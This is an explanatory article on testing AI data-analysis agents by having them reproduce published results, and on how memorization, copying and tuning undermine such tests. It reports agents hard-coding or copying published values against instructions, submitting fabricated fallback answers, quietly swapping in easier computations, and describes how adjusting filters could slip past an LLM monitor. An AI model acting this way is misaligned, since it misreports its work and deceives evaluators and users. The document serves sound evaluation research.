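# Reproducing published results as a test of AI data analysis when the model may have memorized the answer

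## What a known-answer test shows, and how recall weakens it

Language models now work as agents that analyse data in steps. An agent takes a dataset and a question, writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues until it has an answer. A common way to check whether an agent's analyses are correct is to give it the data behind a published study and see whether it reproduces the published value, meaning the number or conclusion printed in the study. This check takes little work because the original researchers have already found the answer. But a model trained on a large share of the world's public text may be able to state the published value from memory, without analysing the data.

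### Known-answer tests in cryptography

In a known-answer test, the tester runs a procedure on an input whose correct output is already known and compares the result with that output. The term is standard in cryptography, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) validates encryption products. In *Modes of Operation Validation System (MOVS)*, Keller and Smid (1998) describe the test for two ciphers, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Skipjack. The tester supplies fixed inputs, the product runs them through its implementation of the cipher, and the tester compares the results with the expected values. NIST withdrew the document in 2018 because both ciphers had gone out of favour, but the method is still used.

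The list for DES comes from NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards. It has 291 sets of key, input text and encrypted output, which together test every part of the cipher (NBS, 1980). For example, DES contains eight substitution tables of 64 entries each, and 19 of the sets are enough to use every entry at least once, so a wrong entry should produce a wrong output. A device could run the whole list in under five minutes.

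Passing is good evidence that a device implements the cipher correctly only if the device computes its outputs. All 291 cases fit in about seven kilobytes, so a device could store them, look up each input, and pass without containing the cipher. Because anyone could read the list, the bureau added a longer test on pseudo-random inputs to make sure that nobody had built the device "expressly to satisfy the announced tests". An operator typed in a starting key and text. The device and the bureau's own DES unit then worked in parallel through eight million encryptions and four million decryptions, using earlier outputs to supply later inputs, with their results compared after every operation.

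Keller and Smid kept this second test, giving the same reason. The current programme still uses both kinds of input. *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (Celi and Hammett, 2026) lists functional tests that use random data in some cases and fixed data in others. Developers can download the public answer lists from NIST's *CAVP Testing* page for informal checks, but passing these does not replace formal validation.

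A known-answer test relies on the assumption that the system being tested does not already hold the answer. With an encryption product, that assumption fails only if somebody cheats. But a language model may already hold the answer without anyone cheating, because models memorize some of their training text as a by-product of training.

The bureau's remedy is also hard to apply to data analysis. The bureau could try as many unfamiliar inputs as it liked because it owned a trusted unit that produced the right output for any of them. A published study comes with one dataset and one set of results, and nobody has a trusted unit that returns the correct analysis of any new dataset. A tester who wants unfamiliar inputs with known answers therefore has to construct them.

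### Reproduction and replication

Checking an agent against a published study is a known-answer test in which the study provides both the input and the listed output. What the agent attempts is a reproduction: obtaining a study's published results again from the same data. Replication asks the same question of new data. (For a simulation study, the same model and settings take the place of the same data.)

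Only reproduction, which applies the same method to the same data, has a known answer. If an agent analyzes a fresh sample and its estimate differs from the published one, the analysis may be at fault, but the original finding may also have been a fluke, or the new population may differ from the old. Reproduction rules out the last two explanations, but a mismatch still may not be the agent's fault, because even competent analysts often fail to reproduce published numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) puts the failure rate above 50% in some fields, even when the original data and code are available.

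Authors do not use "replication" and "reproduction" consistently. In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) uses "replication benchmarks" for tasks in which a system works out a paper's results again from the paper, which is reproduction under the definition above. Abram also describes a dilemma in choosing test problems. A system may find the existing solution to a solved problem rather than work it out, but an unsolved problem may leave the tester with nothing to check the system's answer against.

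### Five routes to a matching number

Suppose a published trial reports that a tutoring programme raised test scores by 4.2 points, and an agent given the trial's data also answers 4.2. The agent may have analysed the data correctly, by dropping the pupils whom the study excluded, fitting the right model and reading off the estimate. The tester hopes it did, but the agent could have arrived at 4.2 in four other ways.

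One is recall, where the model reports a number it learned in training instead of one computed from the supplied data. For example, the code crashes or returns 3.1, and the agent reports the published 4.2 anyway. The model need not have seen the paper itself. Abram points out that a paper's contents also spread through Reddit posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks, and argues that a model's training cutoff, the date after which its main training data contain nothing, is not enough of a safeguard. The agent can also write the recalled number directly into the code instead of computing it. This is called hard-coding, and it is easy to miss in a long script.

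Copying means taking the number from text, files or web pages available during the run. The trial's PDF may be in the same folder as the data, or the agent may search the web and find the abstract. Abram treats recall (training contamination) and copying (retrieval contamination) as separate channels, and a tester has to control both. Cutting off the internet and deleting the PDF will stop copying but not recall.

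An agent can also adjust its analysis until the result matches the published one. For example, it might get 3.1, exclude outliers, add a control variable, change how it handles missing scores, and stop at 4.2. Every line of the final script computes something from the data, so a reader who sees only that script has little reason to be suspicious. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists selecting results after the fact from many attempts as one reason to doubt a machine-written paper. It also reports that only 38% of the 24 runnable systems it classified release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Some developers instruct agents not to adjust their analyses this way. *Scientist World* (2026), a system in which agents turn papers into reusable research environments, includes a prompt that classes both hard-coding the paper's values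 and fitting a stand-in model to the published data as fabrication.

Debugging can be hard to distinguish from adjusting the analysis to match the published result, though. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested agents on machine learning papers and found that their most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A careful researcher makes that comparison and looks for a mistake when the numbers disagree, but should not change the analysis only to make them agree. Hiding the paper does not fully prevent such changes, because a model may remember the published result.

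The last route to the right answer is chance. For example, the agent might forget to exclude some pupils and also weight the schools wrongly, and the two errors might cancel to give 4.2. How often this happens depends on how many answers are possible. An encrypted DES block has 64 bits, so a random output would be right about once in 18 quintillion tries. If the question about the tutoring trial is only whether scores rose or fell, a random guess would be right half the time.

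All five routes can lead to the same reported number, and later work on single-cell biology includes a proof that no one can tell from one run where an answer came from. Asking the agent to explain itself is weak protection because, as Abram notes, a system that has both the starting point and the result can write convincing steps between them without deriving the result.

### What a match is worth

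A short calculation shows how much recall weakens the test. A pipeline is sound if it analyses the data correctly and broken if it does not. An answer matches if it falls within the tolerance, which is the largest distance from the published value that the tester will accept. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how often each kind of pipeline would produce one.

Let s be the chance that a sound pipeline matches. Let r be the chance that a broken pipeline reports the recalled value, in which case it matches for certain. In the remaining 1 − r of cases the broken pipeline reports whatever its faulty analysis produced, and g is the chance that this number matches by accident. A broken pipeline therefore matches with a total chance of r + (1 − r)g. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the number of times more likely a match is from a sound pipeline than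 from a broken one:

likelihood ratio = s / (r + (1 − r)g)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pipeline is sound after a match equal the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. The table uses s = 0.95, g = 0.02 and even prior odds, which correspond to a 50% probability that the pipeline is sound. The last column gives the probability that the pipeline is sound if the answer does not match, also by Bayes' rule.

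| Chance of recall (r) | Broken pipelines that match | Likelihood ratio of a match | Probability sound after a match | Probability sound after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 47.5 | 98% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 8.1 | 89% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 80.4% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |

With no recall, only two broken pipelines in a hundred match by luck, so a match makes the tester nearly certain that the pipeline is sound. If one broken pipeline in ten falls back on memory, a match is only about one-sixth as strong as evidence. If eight in ten do (r = 0.8), broken pipelines match almost as often as sound ones, and a match raises the probability that the pipeline is sound only from 50% to 54%. A miss is more informative at that level of recall, lowering the probability from 50% to 20%.

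Even a small amount of recall can weaken the test substantially. Moving from even odds to 95% confidence requires a ratio of 19, and with these values of s and g, that requires r to be about 3% or less. A stricter tolerance lowers g, but even when g is zero the ratio cannot exceed s / r, which is 9.5 when r is 0.1. Adding more studies doesn't help much either. Even if the matches counted as independent evidence, about 23 of them at r = 0.8 would provide only as much evidence as one match at r = 0.

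The value of 0.95 for s may also be too high, because it assumes that the printed numbers can nearly always be reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a sustained effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers (64%) without the authors' code. If s is 0.64 and there is no recall, a match still raises the tester's confidence to 97%, but a miss lowers it only to 27%, instead of 5%. Errors and gaps in the published record therefore mostly weaken the evidence from a miss, while recall mostly weakens the evidence from a match.

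In the formula, r should cover copying and adjusting as well as recall, since each lets a broken pipeline arrive at the published value regardless of what is wrong with it. If the paper is in the folder, r may be close to 1. To estimate recall alone, the tester can ask the model for the answer with no data or tools. ReplicationBench, an astrophysics benchmark, used this closed-book probe. The estimate is rough because a model may be able to recall a number and still report the wrong one that its code produced, and column names in a real dataset may prompt recall that a bare question does not.

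### How well agents reproduce papers now

In late 2026, AI agents' success rates at reproducing published results range from about 14% to 100%, depending on what the agents receive and what the graders require. Rerunning a paper's released code is a nearly solved problem. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports 100% for the top agent and 97.4% for each of the next four.

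Salunkhe and colleagues varied how much the original authors had released. Their best agent at each level reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 15% where it had to write the code. They tested none of the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the figures understate what agents can do. Their grading method is of more lasting interest than these figures. The agents had the target value from the start and could easily copy it, so a second language model traced each reported number back to the run that produced it. Numbers copied from the paper or hard-coded into the script scored zero.

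*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) went further and ignored the agents' own outputs. In each of its 93 tasks, across fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, the agent must rebuild an experiment from a paper using the field's specialist software. The graders then delete the agent's outputs, rerun its workflow from scratch with the network off, and score only the regenerated results. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average partial score of 59.08%, but it passed the 90% mark for full reproduction on only 13 tasks (13.98%). On 71 tasks, no agent achieved full reproduction. Many workflows ran properly but simulated the wrong thing. Averaged over the ten agents, scores were around 62% each for building the model and running it, but 43% for supporting the paper's claim with the results.

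A newer study, *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports a much higher success rate. Agents tried to rebuild results from 59 papers on computational quantum science, and Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5 succeeded on about 93%. Experts had first repaired the tasks. Of the original 60 papers, 18 had gaps or contradictions among text, code and results, and the team dropped one of these as beyond repair. Little of the gap comes from Opus 5.5 being newer than the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The older Opus 5, also running in Claude Code, reached about 85% on the quantum papers but 7.53% full reproduction on PaperBenchX, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and from what counts as success. A check on the final number could miss the failures that Du and colleagues describe, which include agents replacing the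 required computation with a less demanding one and shrinking the problem without mentioning it.

These rates can also inform the starting odds in the calculation, which need not be even. Suppose a tester puts the probability that a pipeline is sound at 14% before seeing a result. A match then raises it to 89% with no recall, 57% at r = 0.1 and 16% at r = 0.8. A tester who starts from 93% ends at 94% even at r = 0.8, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the agent's record on other papers rather than from the match.

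## Iris, Titanic and other datasets that models have memorized

A model may have memorized a study's data as well as its results. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of memorized tables. It mainly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from 2023 and early 2024. Those models are now old, but the paper's tests are still the usual starting point.

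### Four tests for a memorized table

Most public tables circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with one row per line and commas between the values, so they can end up in training text like any other document. Bordt and colleagues therefore checked whether a model could continue such a file exactly. Their prompts used worked examples from other datasets to demonstrate the task without revealing more of the table under test.

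Iris is a table of 150 flowers, with four measurements in centimetres and a species for each. One row reads 5.8, 4, 1.2, 0.2, Iris-setosa, and the next reads 5.7, 4.4, 1.5, 0.4, Iris-setosa. The header test prompts the model with the first few rows of the file and checks whether it produces the rows that follow. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file, so if the prompt ends with the 5.8 row, the model passes only if it returns the whole 5.7 row. The first token test uses the same prompt but scores only the first token (the short chunk of text that a model handles as a unit) of the new row.

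In the feature completion test, the model has to fill in one nearly unique value in a row, given all the others. Iris has no suitable column because its measurements have only one decimal place and repeat too often. In the Titanic passenger list, the missing value is the passenger's name.

GPT-4 completed 125 of 136 Iris rows exactly. One flower's measurements do not determine those of the next flower in the file, even if someone who knows irises might guess that it is another setosa with short petals. The only plausible way to get so many rows exactly right is to have seen them before. However, interpreting the count requires considering how predictable the table is. Iris contains near-duplicates that a model could get right by luck, and in one run on a credit dataset, the only row GPT-4 got right was a common duplicate consisting of repeated −9s.

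Failing the tests proves much less, because the model may have memorized the table and still not produce it for a particular prompt. Bordt and colleagues say that little is known about how often this happens. In an earlier version of the paper, *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024), GPT-4 said in an ordinary chat that it did not know the column names of a credit dataset from the company FICO. It listed them once the prompt showed the same task done for other tables.

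### Which tables GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized

The table gives the number of exact completions for eight of the eleven datasets that Bordt and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Rows, GPT-3.5 | Rows, GPT-4 | Near-unique values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (passengers) | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris (flowers) | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column |
| Wine (chemical measurements) | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
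| Diabetes (patients) | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO (credit records) | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic (invented passengers) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

The first six datasets were freely available online before 2021, and both models passed the header test on all of them. For Adult and California Housing, the evidence of memorization covers only the opening rows, which data scientists often print at the top of their notebooks. Length may be part of the reason, since California Housing has 20,640 rows.

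Neither model showed signs of having memorized FICO or any of the four datasets that became available later. FICO's data are free, but users must sign an agreement before downloading the file from Google Drive, so web crawlers may never have reached it. Both models knew the column names, which could have come from papers that discuss the dataset. Bordt and colleagues add that the models may have seen the file without memorizing it, or that the tests may have failed to detect memorization.

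### Accuracy after reformatting

To find out whether memorization inflates scores, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labelled rows and asked them to predict the outcome for another row, such as whether a passenger survived. The models had no code to run. Each dataset came in four formats:

- Original: the values as they stand in the file, with a prompt that names the dataset.
- Perturbed: the same prompt, but with digits changed by about 1% and new names and identifiers.
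- Task: the perturbed data with reworded column names ("BMI" becomes "Body mass index"), recoded categories and rounded numbers, and no dataset name in the prompt.
- Statistical: columns called X1, X2 and so on, with every number rescaled to a common mean and spread.

These changes barely affect the prediction problem, so a conventional statistical method does about equally well on all four. After noise and reformatting, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorized datasets but did not change significantly on the new ones. GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on three of the five memorized datasets in the original format and on one in the task format.

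Results for individual datasets vary a lot around the average. GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic fell from 96% to 82% when only digits and identifiers changed. On Diabetes it went from 74% to 73%, even though GPT-4 could recite many of the rows, so a model can memorize a table without using it for a given task.

The statistical format also lowered accuracy on most of the new datasets, for example from 62% to 48% for GPT-4 on a table about commuting. Memorization cannot explain that drop, because the datasets were new. A competent analyst would use a column name such as "glucose", so removing it makes the problem harder for anyone. A tester who disguises a dataset this heavily cannot tell whether a lower score means that the model had memorized the data or that it needed the column names.

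Bordt and colleagues found a larger effect in financial forecasts. They gave the models 20 days of exchange rates or share prices and asked for the next day's value. For 2020, before the training cutoff, GPT-4's average error was 0.07% on the NASDAQ index and 0.25% on Netflix shares. For 2022, after the cutoff, the errors were 1.30% and 1.60%, slightly worse than repeating the previous day's price. The dollar–euro error rose from 0.14% to 0.59%, compared with 0.44% for repeating the previous day's rate. Share prices were turbulent in 2020, so calmer markets do not explain the lower errors that year. A tester who had only the 2020 figures could have concluded that GPT-4 was extraordinarily good at forecasting.

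### Rows, identity and published finding

A model may have memorized a dataset's rows, its identity (what the dataset is and what people usually do with it), or the finding published from it. Each of these can undermine a reproduction check in a different way.

Memorizing a dataset's rows is often the least harmful kind of memorization, because the agent receives the data anyway and still has to analyse them correctly to reach the published value. It matters more if the supplied file fails to load or differs from the public version. The agent could then type in the data from memory, or load the copy of Iris that comes with the Python library scikit-learn, and reach the published value without reading the file. Memorized rows also matter when the task is to predict outcomes that the tester has held back, because the model may already know them.

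Identity can supply the method. Suppose an agent receives a sample of blood cells that introductory courses use to teach single-cell analysis. The tutorial discards cells above a certain threshold, sorts the rest into a set number of groups and names each group. An agent that recognizes the sample can repeat those steps with the same settings, without checking whether they suit the data. Its code contains no copied results, and rerunning it gives the same correct answer. But on an unfamiliar tissue, the tutorial's threshold might throw away healthy cells. The match is good evidence that the pipeline works on the tutorial sample and weak evidence that it works on anything else. (Special-casing, where code treats a recognized dataset differently, is a more blatant form of the same problem.)

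A model that has memorized a published finding can report it without analyzing the data, even if it hasn't memorized the dataset's rows. FICO's registration step may keep the records out of training text, but it doesn't keep out results printed in papers. A model can therefore show no sign of having memorized a dataset on all four tests and still have memorized the published value. Conversely, a model that can reproduce the Iris dataset may never have been trained on a particular statistic computed from it.

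GPT-3.5 could generate new rows for California Housing that were not copies of the real data but had matching correlations. Bordt and colleagues call this learning rather than memorization. Such a model might come close to a published correlation without remembering either the data or the paper, especially if the tester allows a wide tolerance.

### Newer models and familiar tables

Later results on completing rows are mixed. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the four tests on six open models. None completed any rows of Adult, and the best model on Titanic completed 12 of 250. On Iris, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen completed 182 of 250 rows, while the 14-billion-parameter version completed one.

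Silvestri and colleagues then tried an easier test, in which the model had to pick a row's missing values from five options or pick the real row out of five. They detected contamination in four of eight public datasets: Adult, Iris, Titanic and a table of credit card defaults. The signal was generally stronger in larger models. However, they counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing, and knowing which values are typical could be enough for that. On Titanic, accuracy stayed fairly high even after the researchers shuffled the columns independently, which breaks up the real passengers' records. It fell much further when they disguised the names and values, which suggests that the models did know something about this dataset in particular. As with the older tests, a negative result does not show that a model never saw the data.

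Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, shows clearer signs of familiarity with these datasets. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) gave it the labelled rows of every class except one, then asked it to label rows from the missing class. The missing label was not in the prompt, so all eight conventional classifiers, which learn only from the rows provided, scored zero. Opus 4.6 recovered the original labels almost perfectly on Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and largely recovered them on two others.

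Garnelo and Czarnecki take this as direct evidence of memorization, but recognizing the dataset might be enough to produce the result. A model that recognizes Iris and knows that it covers three species could assign the missing label to any flower that fits neither of the other two, without remembering any rows. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* describes a similar difference between recognizing a dataset and recalling its contents in a 2025 test of Qwen2.5-32B. When asked about a file called adult.csv, the model did not reproduce the exact column names but did explain that people use the dataset to predict income from census data.

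Checks of this kind are still uncommon. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found that all five papers it examined on language models for tables used public datasets that were almost certainly in the training data, and that none tested for contamination. Nobody appears to have run comparable tests on the natural sciences' tutorial datasets, including the standard single-cell samples, though the results for Iris and the breast cancer data make it likely that models would recognize those samples.

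### Economic series

Economic statistics resemble published values more closely, since each is a single number that many web pages repeat. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past figures, giving only the name of the series and the date. Its average error on the US unemployment rate was 0.03 percentage points for dates before its training cutoff and 0.26 points for dates after it. For the daily level of the S&P 500 share index, the error rose from 0.61% to 16.87%.

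Telling the model not to use its memory did not help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards, but only 40% of the time on the few quarters after its real training cutoff. Masking identifying details was also unreliable. GPT-4o identified every Apple, Meta and Microsoft earnings call even with the companies, places, dates and numbers masked.

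A tester can sometimes tell from a reported figure that the model recalled it. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that models reproduce some recent statistics precisely but are less accurate on older ones, and that they mix first-published figures with later revisions. So if the supplied file holds only first estimates and the agent reports a revised figure, that number did not come from the file.

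In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a model's errors to test whether its memory affected its forecasts. When given dates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reproduced the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index from memory with a typical error of 0.09 points. Lin and colleagues then removed the dates and showed the model only prices, policy settings and headlines. The model identified the exact month in 81% of queries, and its estimates of the index were off by an average of 2.2 points.

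Their forecasting system, in which GPT-6 Luna plays the part of many households, works from the same undated information. If its forecasts came from memory, they should contain the model's recall errors. In a regression, pure copying would give a coefficient of 1 on those errors, but the estimate was −0.13 (standard error 0.12). The system's advantage over repeating last month's index was also largest in the months the model remembered badly. So a model can recognize the period without its memory showing up in the answer. But this system asks each household only whether conditions have changed, and never shows it the index. An agent with a published value to reproduce can use what it remembers more directly.

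A model cannot recall a figure that nobody has published yet, so forecasting such figures avoids the problem of memorization. In *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT matched standard benchmarks when it simulated past inflation forecasts, but its real-time forecasts were mostly inaccurate and out of date. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran four agents live with web search for six months, and the best, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists. When the agents kept running after an official release, their estimates jumped to the published number because they were copying it.

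A correct answer about a past figure does not always come from memory either. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gave models a date and asked whether US growth that quarter was above 2%. It scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a randomly chosen low-growth one, so random guessing should give 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 could not have memorized later quarters, but it scored 0.60 on them, apparently because its assumptions about dates happened to fit the period. Six of seven modern open models did better than a comparison model that had no access to the outcomes, which is evidence of recall. Closed-book probes for published values need a similar comparison, because a model that was not trained on a paper can still guess some of its results.

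## ReplicationBench: guessing the answers without running any code

*ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can reproduce astrophysics papers. It also used a closed-book test to measure how often the same models could give the published values without running any code.

### Tasks and grading

ReplicationBench has 111 tasks drawn from 20 peer-reviewed papers. Ye and colleagues chose papers whose main results can be computed in less than six hours on an ordinary workstation with one graphics processor. They worked with an author of each paper, and these authors wrote most of the tasks. The agent receives the data, the task instructions and the text of the paper with the target values hidden. It can run Python and shell commands for up to six hours, then submits its numbers in a fixed format.

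A program compares each number with the published value, using a tolerance that the authors set to allow for differences between correct analyses, such as those from random sampling. If a task asks for several numbers, the agent gets credit only if all are right.

Tasks range from a few minutes of an expert's time to several weeks. One of the easiest uses the second data release from Gaia, a space telescope that measures the positions, distances and motions of stars. The task comes from Bennett and Bovy (2018), in *Vertical waves in the solar neighbourhood in Gaia DR2*, who studied how stars are spread above and below the mid-plane of the Milky Way. The agent has to count the stars that meet four conditions:

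- The parallax, a small apparent shift from which astronomers calculate distance, is positive.
- The parallax is more than five times its measurement error.
- The catalogue gives a radial velocity, the star's speed towards or away from us.
- The star lies within 250 parsecs (about 800 light years) of the Sun, measured along the plane of the galaxy.

The expected answer is 864,268. An agent that omits the distance condition will get more than six million, so the count is a good test of whether the agent applied the conditions correctly.

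### Exact counts and rounded constants

Bennett and Bovy's paper is better known for its estimate of the Sun's height above the mid-plane, 20.8 ± 0.3 parsecs, than for its star count. The height is also much easier to guess. Harbor's *replicationbench*, a version of the benchmark adapted to a common testing format, lists two tasks about the height alongside the star count.

If a model knows only that the count is between 800,000 and 900,000, a random guess in that range has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exactly right. If it knows that the height is between 15 and 25 parsecs, and the tester accepts anything within 0.3 parsecs of 20.8, a random guess has a 6% chance of being accepted. The tolerance matters as much as the number of digits. If the tester accepted any count within 1% of the right one, the chance of guessing it would rise to about 17%.

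The height is also easier to memorize than the star count. It appears in the paper's abstract, and later papers repeat it, including the review *Milky Way dynamics in light of Gaia* (2025). The star count is a detail in the data section that few other authors have reason to quote.

However, a competent analyst may miss a long exact count by a few stars for some trivial reason, and with zero tolerance the tester would count that as a failure. If an agent reports 864,268, the tester can rule out a lucky guess, but the model may still have memorized the number.

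Requiring several related numbers makes guessing harder without a tiny tolerance. In one task from ReplicationBench-Plus, an additional set of 58 tasks, the model must give the locations of three peaks in the mass distribution of merging black holes, with a 90% interval for each, which makes nine numbers. If a model had a 30% chance of guessing each one independently, it would get all nine right about once in 50,000 tries. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that gets a peak's location right can also make a reasonable guess at its interval. A language model drafted these tasks and experts reviewed them. The model was told to avoid answers of zero and anything easy to guess from background knowledge, to choose the smaller tolerance when in doubt, and to ask for a result's uncertainty as well as its value.

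### The closed-book probe

Ye and colleagues removed the tools for running code from the ordinary evaluation and required the model to submit its best guess for every task. Under the ordinary instructions, the model should leave a task blank if it cannot compute the answer. They ran the probe ten times per paper and averaged the results, both with and without letting the model reason at length before answering.

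All the rates were below 9%. The table compares them with the ordinary scores for five models. Ye and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Claude had the best ordinary score, 22%.

| Model | Correct without code | Correct without code, with reasoning | Ordinary score | Rate with reasoning as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6% | 8.1% | 19.3% | 42% |
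| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1% | 5.4% | 18.3% | 30% |
| o3 | 8.0% | 8.3% | 13.6% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.9% | 6.0% | 10.6% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 100% |

A rate of 8% is large compared with a score of 19%. But the last column does not show what share of their correct answers the agents guessed, because in the ordinary runs they were told not to guess, and some left many tasks blank. For example, o4-mini completed only 58% of the tasks in the ordinary runs, whereas it had to answer all of them in the probe.

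How much guessing adds to a score depends on how often an agent guesses after failing. Let c be the share of tasks that the agent computes correctly, p the closed-book rate, and u the chance that it submits a guess when its analysis fails. If its guesses are as good on the failed tasks as on the rest, then:

score = c + (1 − c) × u × p

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.3%, with a closed-book rate p of 8.1%. If it always guessed after failing (u = 1), c would be 12.2%, and guesses would account for 7.1 of the 19.3 points, or more than a third. If it guessed after one failure in ten, they would account for only 0.7 points. The same p matters much less for a stronger agent. An agent that scored 90% would gain less than one point even if it guessed after every failure, because it would have few failures.

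We can estimate r, the chance that a broken pipeline reports the published value anyway, as u times p. If u is 1, r is about 0.08. With the other quantities at the values used earlier, this lowers the likelihood ratio of a match from 47.5 to about 9.6.

But r may differ greatly from task to task. An average of 8% could mean that the model gets every task right 8% of the time, or that it always gets the same nine tasks right and the rest wrong. In the second case, a match on one of those nine is nearly useless as evidence that the model can do the analysis, while a match on any other task is as strong as if the model had memorized nothing. A tester can run the probe several times and drop the tasks that the model keeps getting right.

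### Hiding the values in the paper

The probe only works if the agent can't read the answers in the paper, so Ye and colleagues masked them. They split each paper into roughly paragraph-length chunks and had a language model copy out each chunk with the target values replaced by a placeholder. They gave the model the task descriptions and expected answers so it could identify what to hide. A language model then searched the masked text for any remaining answers. Ye and colleagues also removed the figures. Masking and checking the text cost less than $5 per paper.

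The masking still missed some values. In *candid thoughts on ReplicationBench* (2025), Christine Ye, the benchmark's first author, describes finding several problems with the masking by reading runs with suspiciously high scores, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini.

Ye and colleagues repeated the evaluation with unmasked papers to learn what agents would do when they could see the answers. They still instructed the agents not to use the paper's values, and called doing so cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 19% to 46%. They reported that certain agents' scores rose by 15 to 20 points or more, and found that the agents copied values instead of computing them, often after several failed attempts.

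Other models' scores changed less, and some of the changes may be noise, because each unmasked score comes from a single run. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower with the values visible. *ResearchBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the experiment, run on 22 papers, which gives some idea of which results are stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again reached 46% with unmasked papers, up from 13% with masked ones, and o4-mini also improved in both versions. Unmasking lowered o3's score in the earlier version but raised it in the later one.

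These results give a rough value of r for copying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 81% of the tasks with masked papers. Unmasking them raised its score by 27 percentage points, turning about a third of those failures into matches. With r at 0.33, the likelihood ratio of a match is only about 2.8. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the same comparison shows no sign of copying. Leaving the paper in the folder can therefore greatly weaken the test for one model and make little difference for another, and testers can't tell which will happen without trying it.

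Masking leaves the rest of the paper in place, and an agent might work out a hidden number from the others. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) separate the agent from the paper more fully. They give it a description of the methods and the data, and it uses these to rebuild the results.

### Fallback guesses

Experts who read the agents' runs also sometimes found invented answers, or "best-guess fallback" values that an agent submitted when its own calculation failed. Ye quotes one expert who reported that an agent had skipped a fit and "estimated via visual inspection" instead.

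For *ReplicationBench*, ten researchers each examined runs by three models on one of their own papers, around 30 runs in all. They judged 80% of the runs clean. About 10% raised minor concerns, such as an unexplained jump in the reasoning. Another 10% or so, about three runs, were strongly suspicious or blatant cases of cheating, including some with completely fabricated results. Each researcher reviewed the paper on which the agents had scored highest, so cheating may have been more common in this sample than in the benchmark as a whole.

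Ye and colleagues then tried using a second language model as a monitor, which reads the record of a run and looks for guessed answers so that the grader can penalize them. They found that such monitors "can easily catch" guessing, but they do not report how often a monitor misses a guess or flags an honest run. After improving the instructions and the masking, they saw no evidence of guessing or cheating in their final runs.

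Guesses were easy to catch partly because the agents tended to disclose them. Ye notes that the models' reasoning or code comments usually mention a fallback answer or a skipped step. Undisclosed guesses would be harder to catch. Suppose an agent's code counts 870,112 stars, but the agent reports 864,268. A monitor can still catch this by checking whether the reported number appears in the code's output. That check fails if the agent instead adjusts its conditions for counting stars until the code returns the number it memorized.

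Agents also fall back on simpler methods. In one run on another Gaia paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's filters removed every star. After several attempts to fix them, it switched to a simpler analysis that was wrong. The result came from the data, so a monitor that looks only for guesses would have no reason to flag it. Comparing the result with the published value is the better safeguard here, if the tolerance is tight enough to exclude the wrong method's answer.

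### What the probe can miss

Ye and colleagues warn that contamination could be higher than their closed-book rate, which measures only what a model recalls when given these tasks. A different prompt might elicit more. For example, GPT-4 listed the FICO dataset's column names only after seeing examples from other tables.

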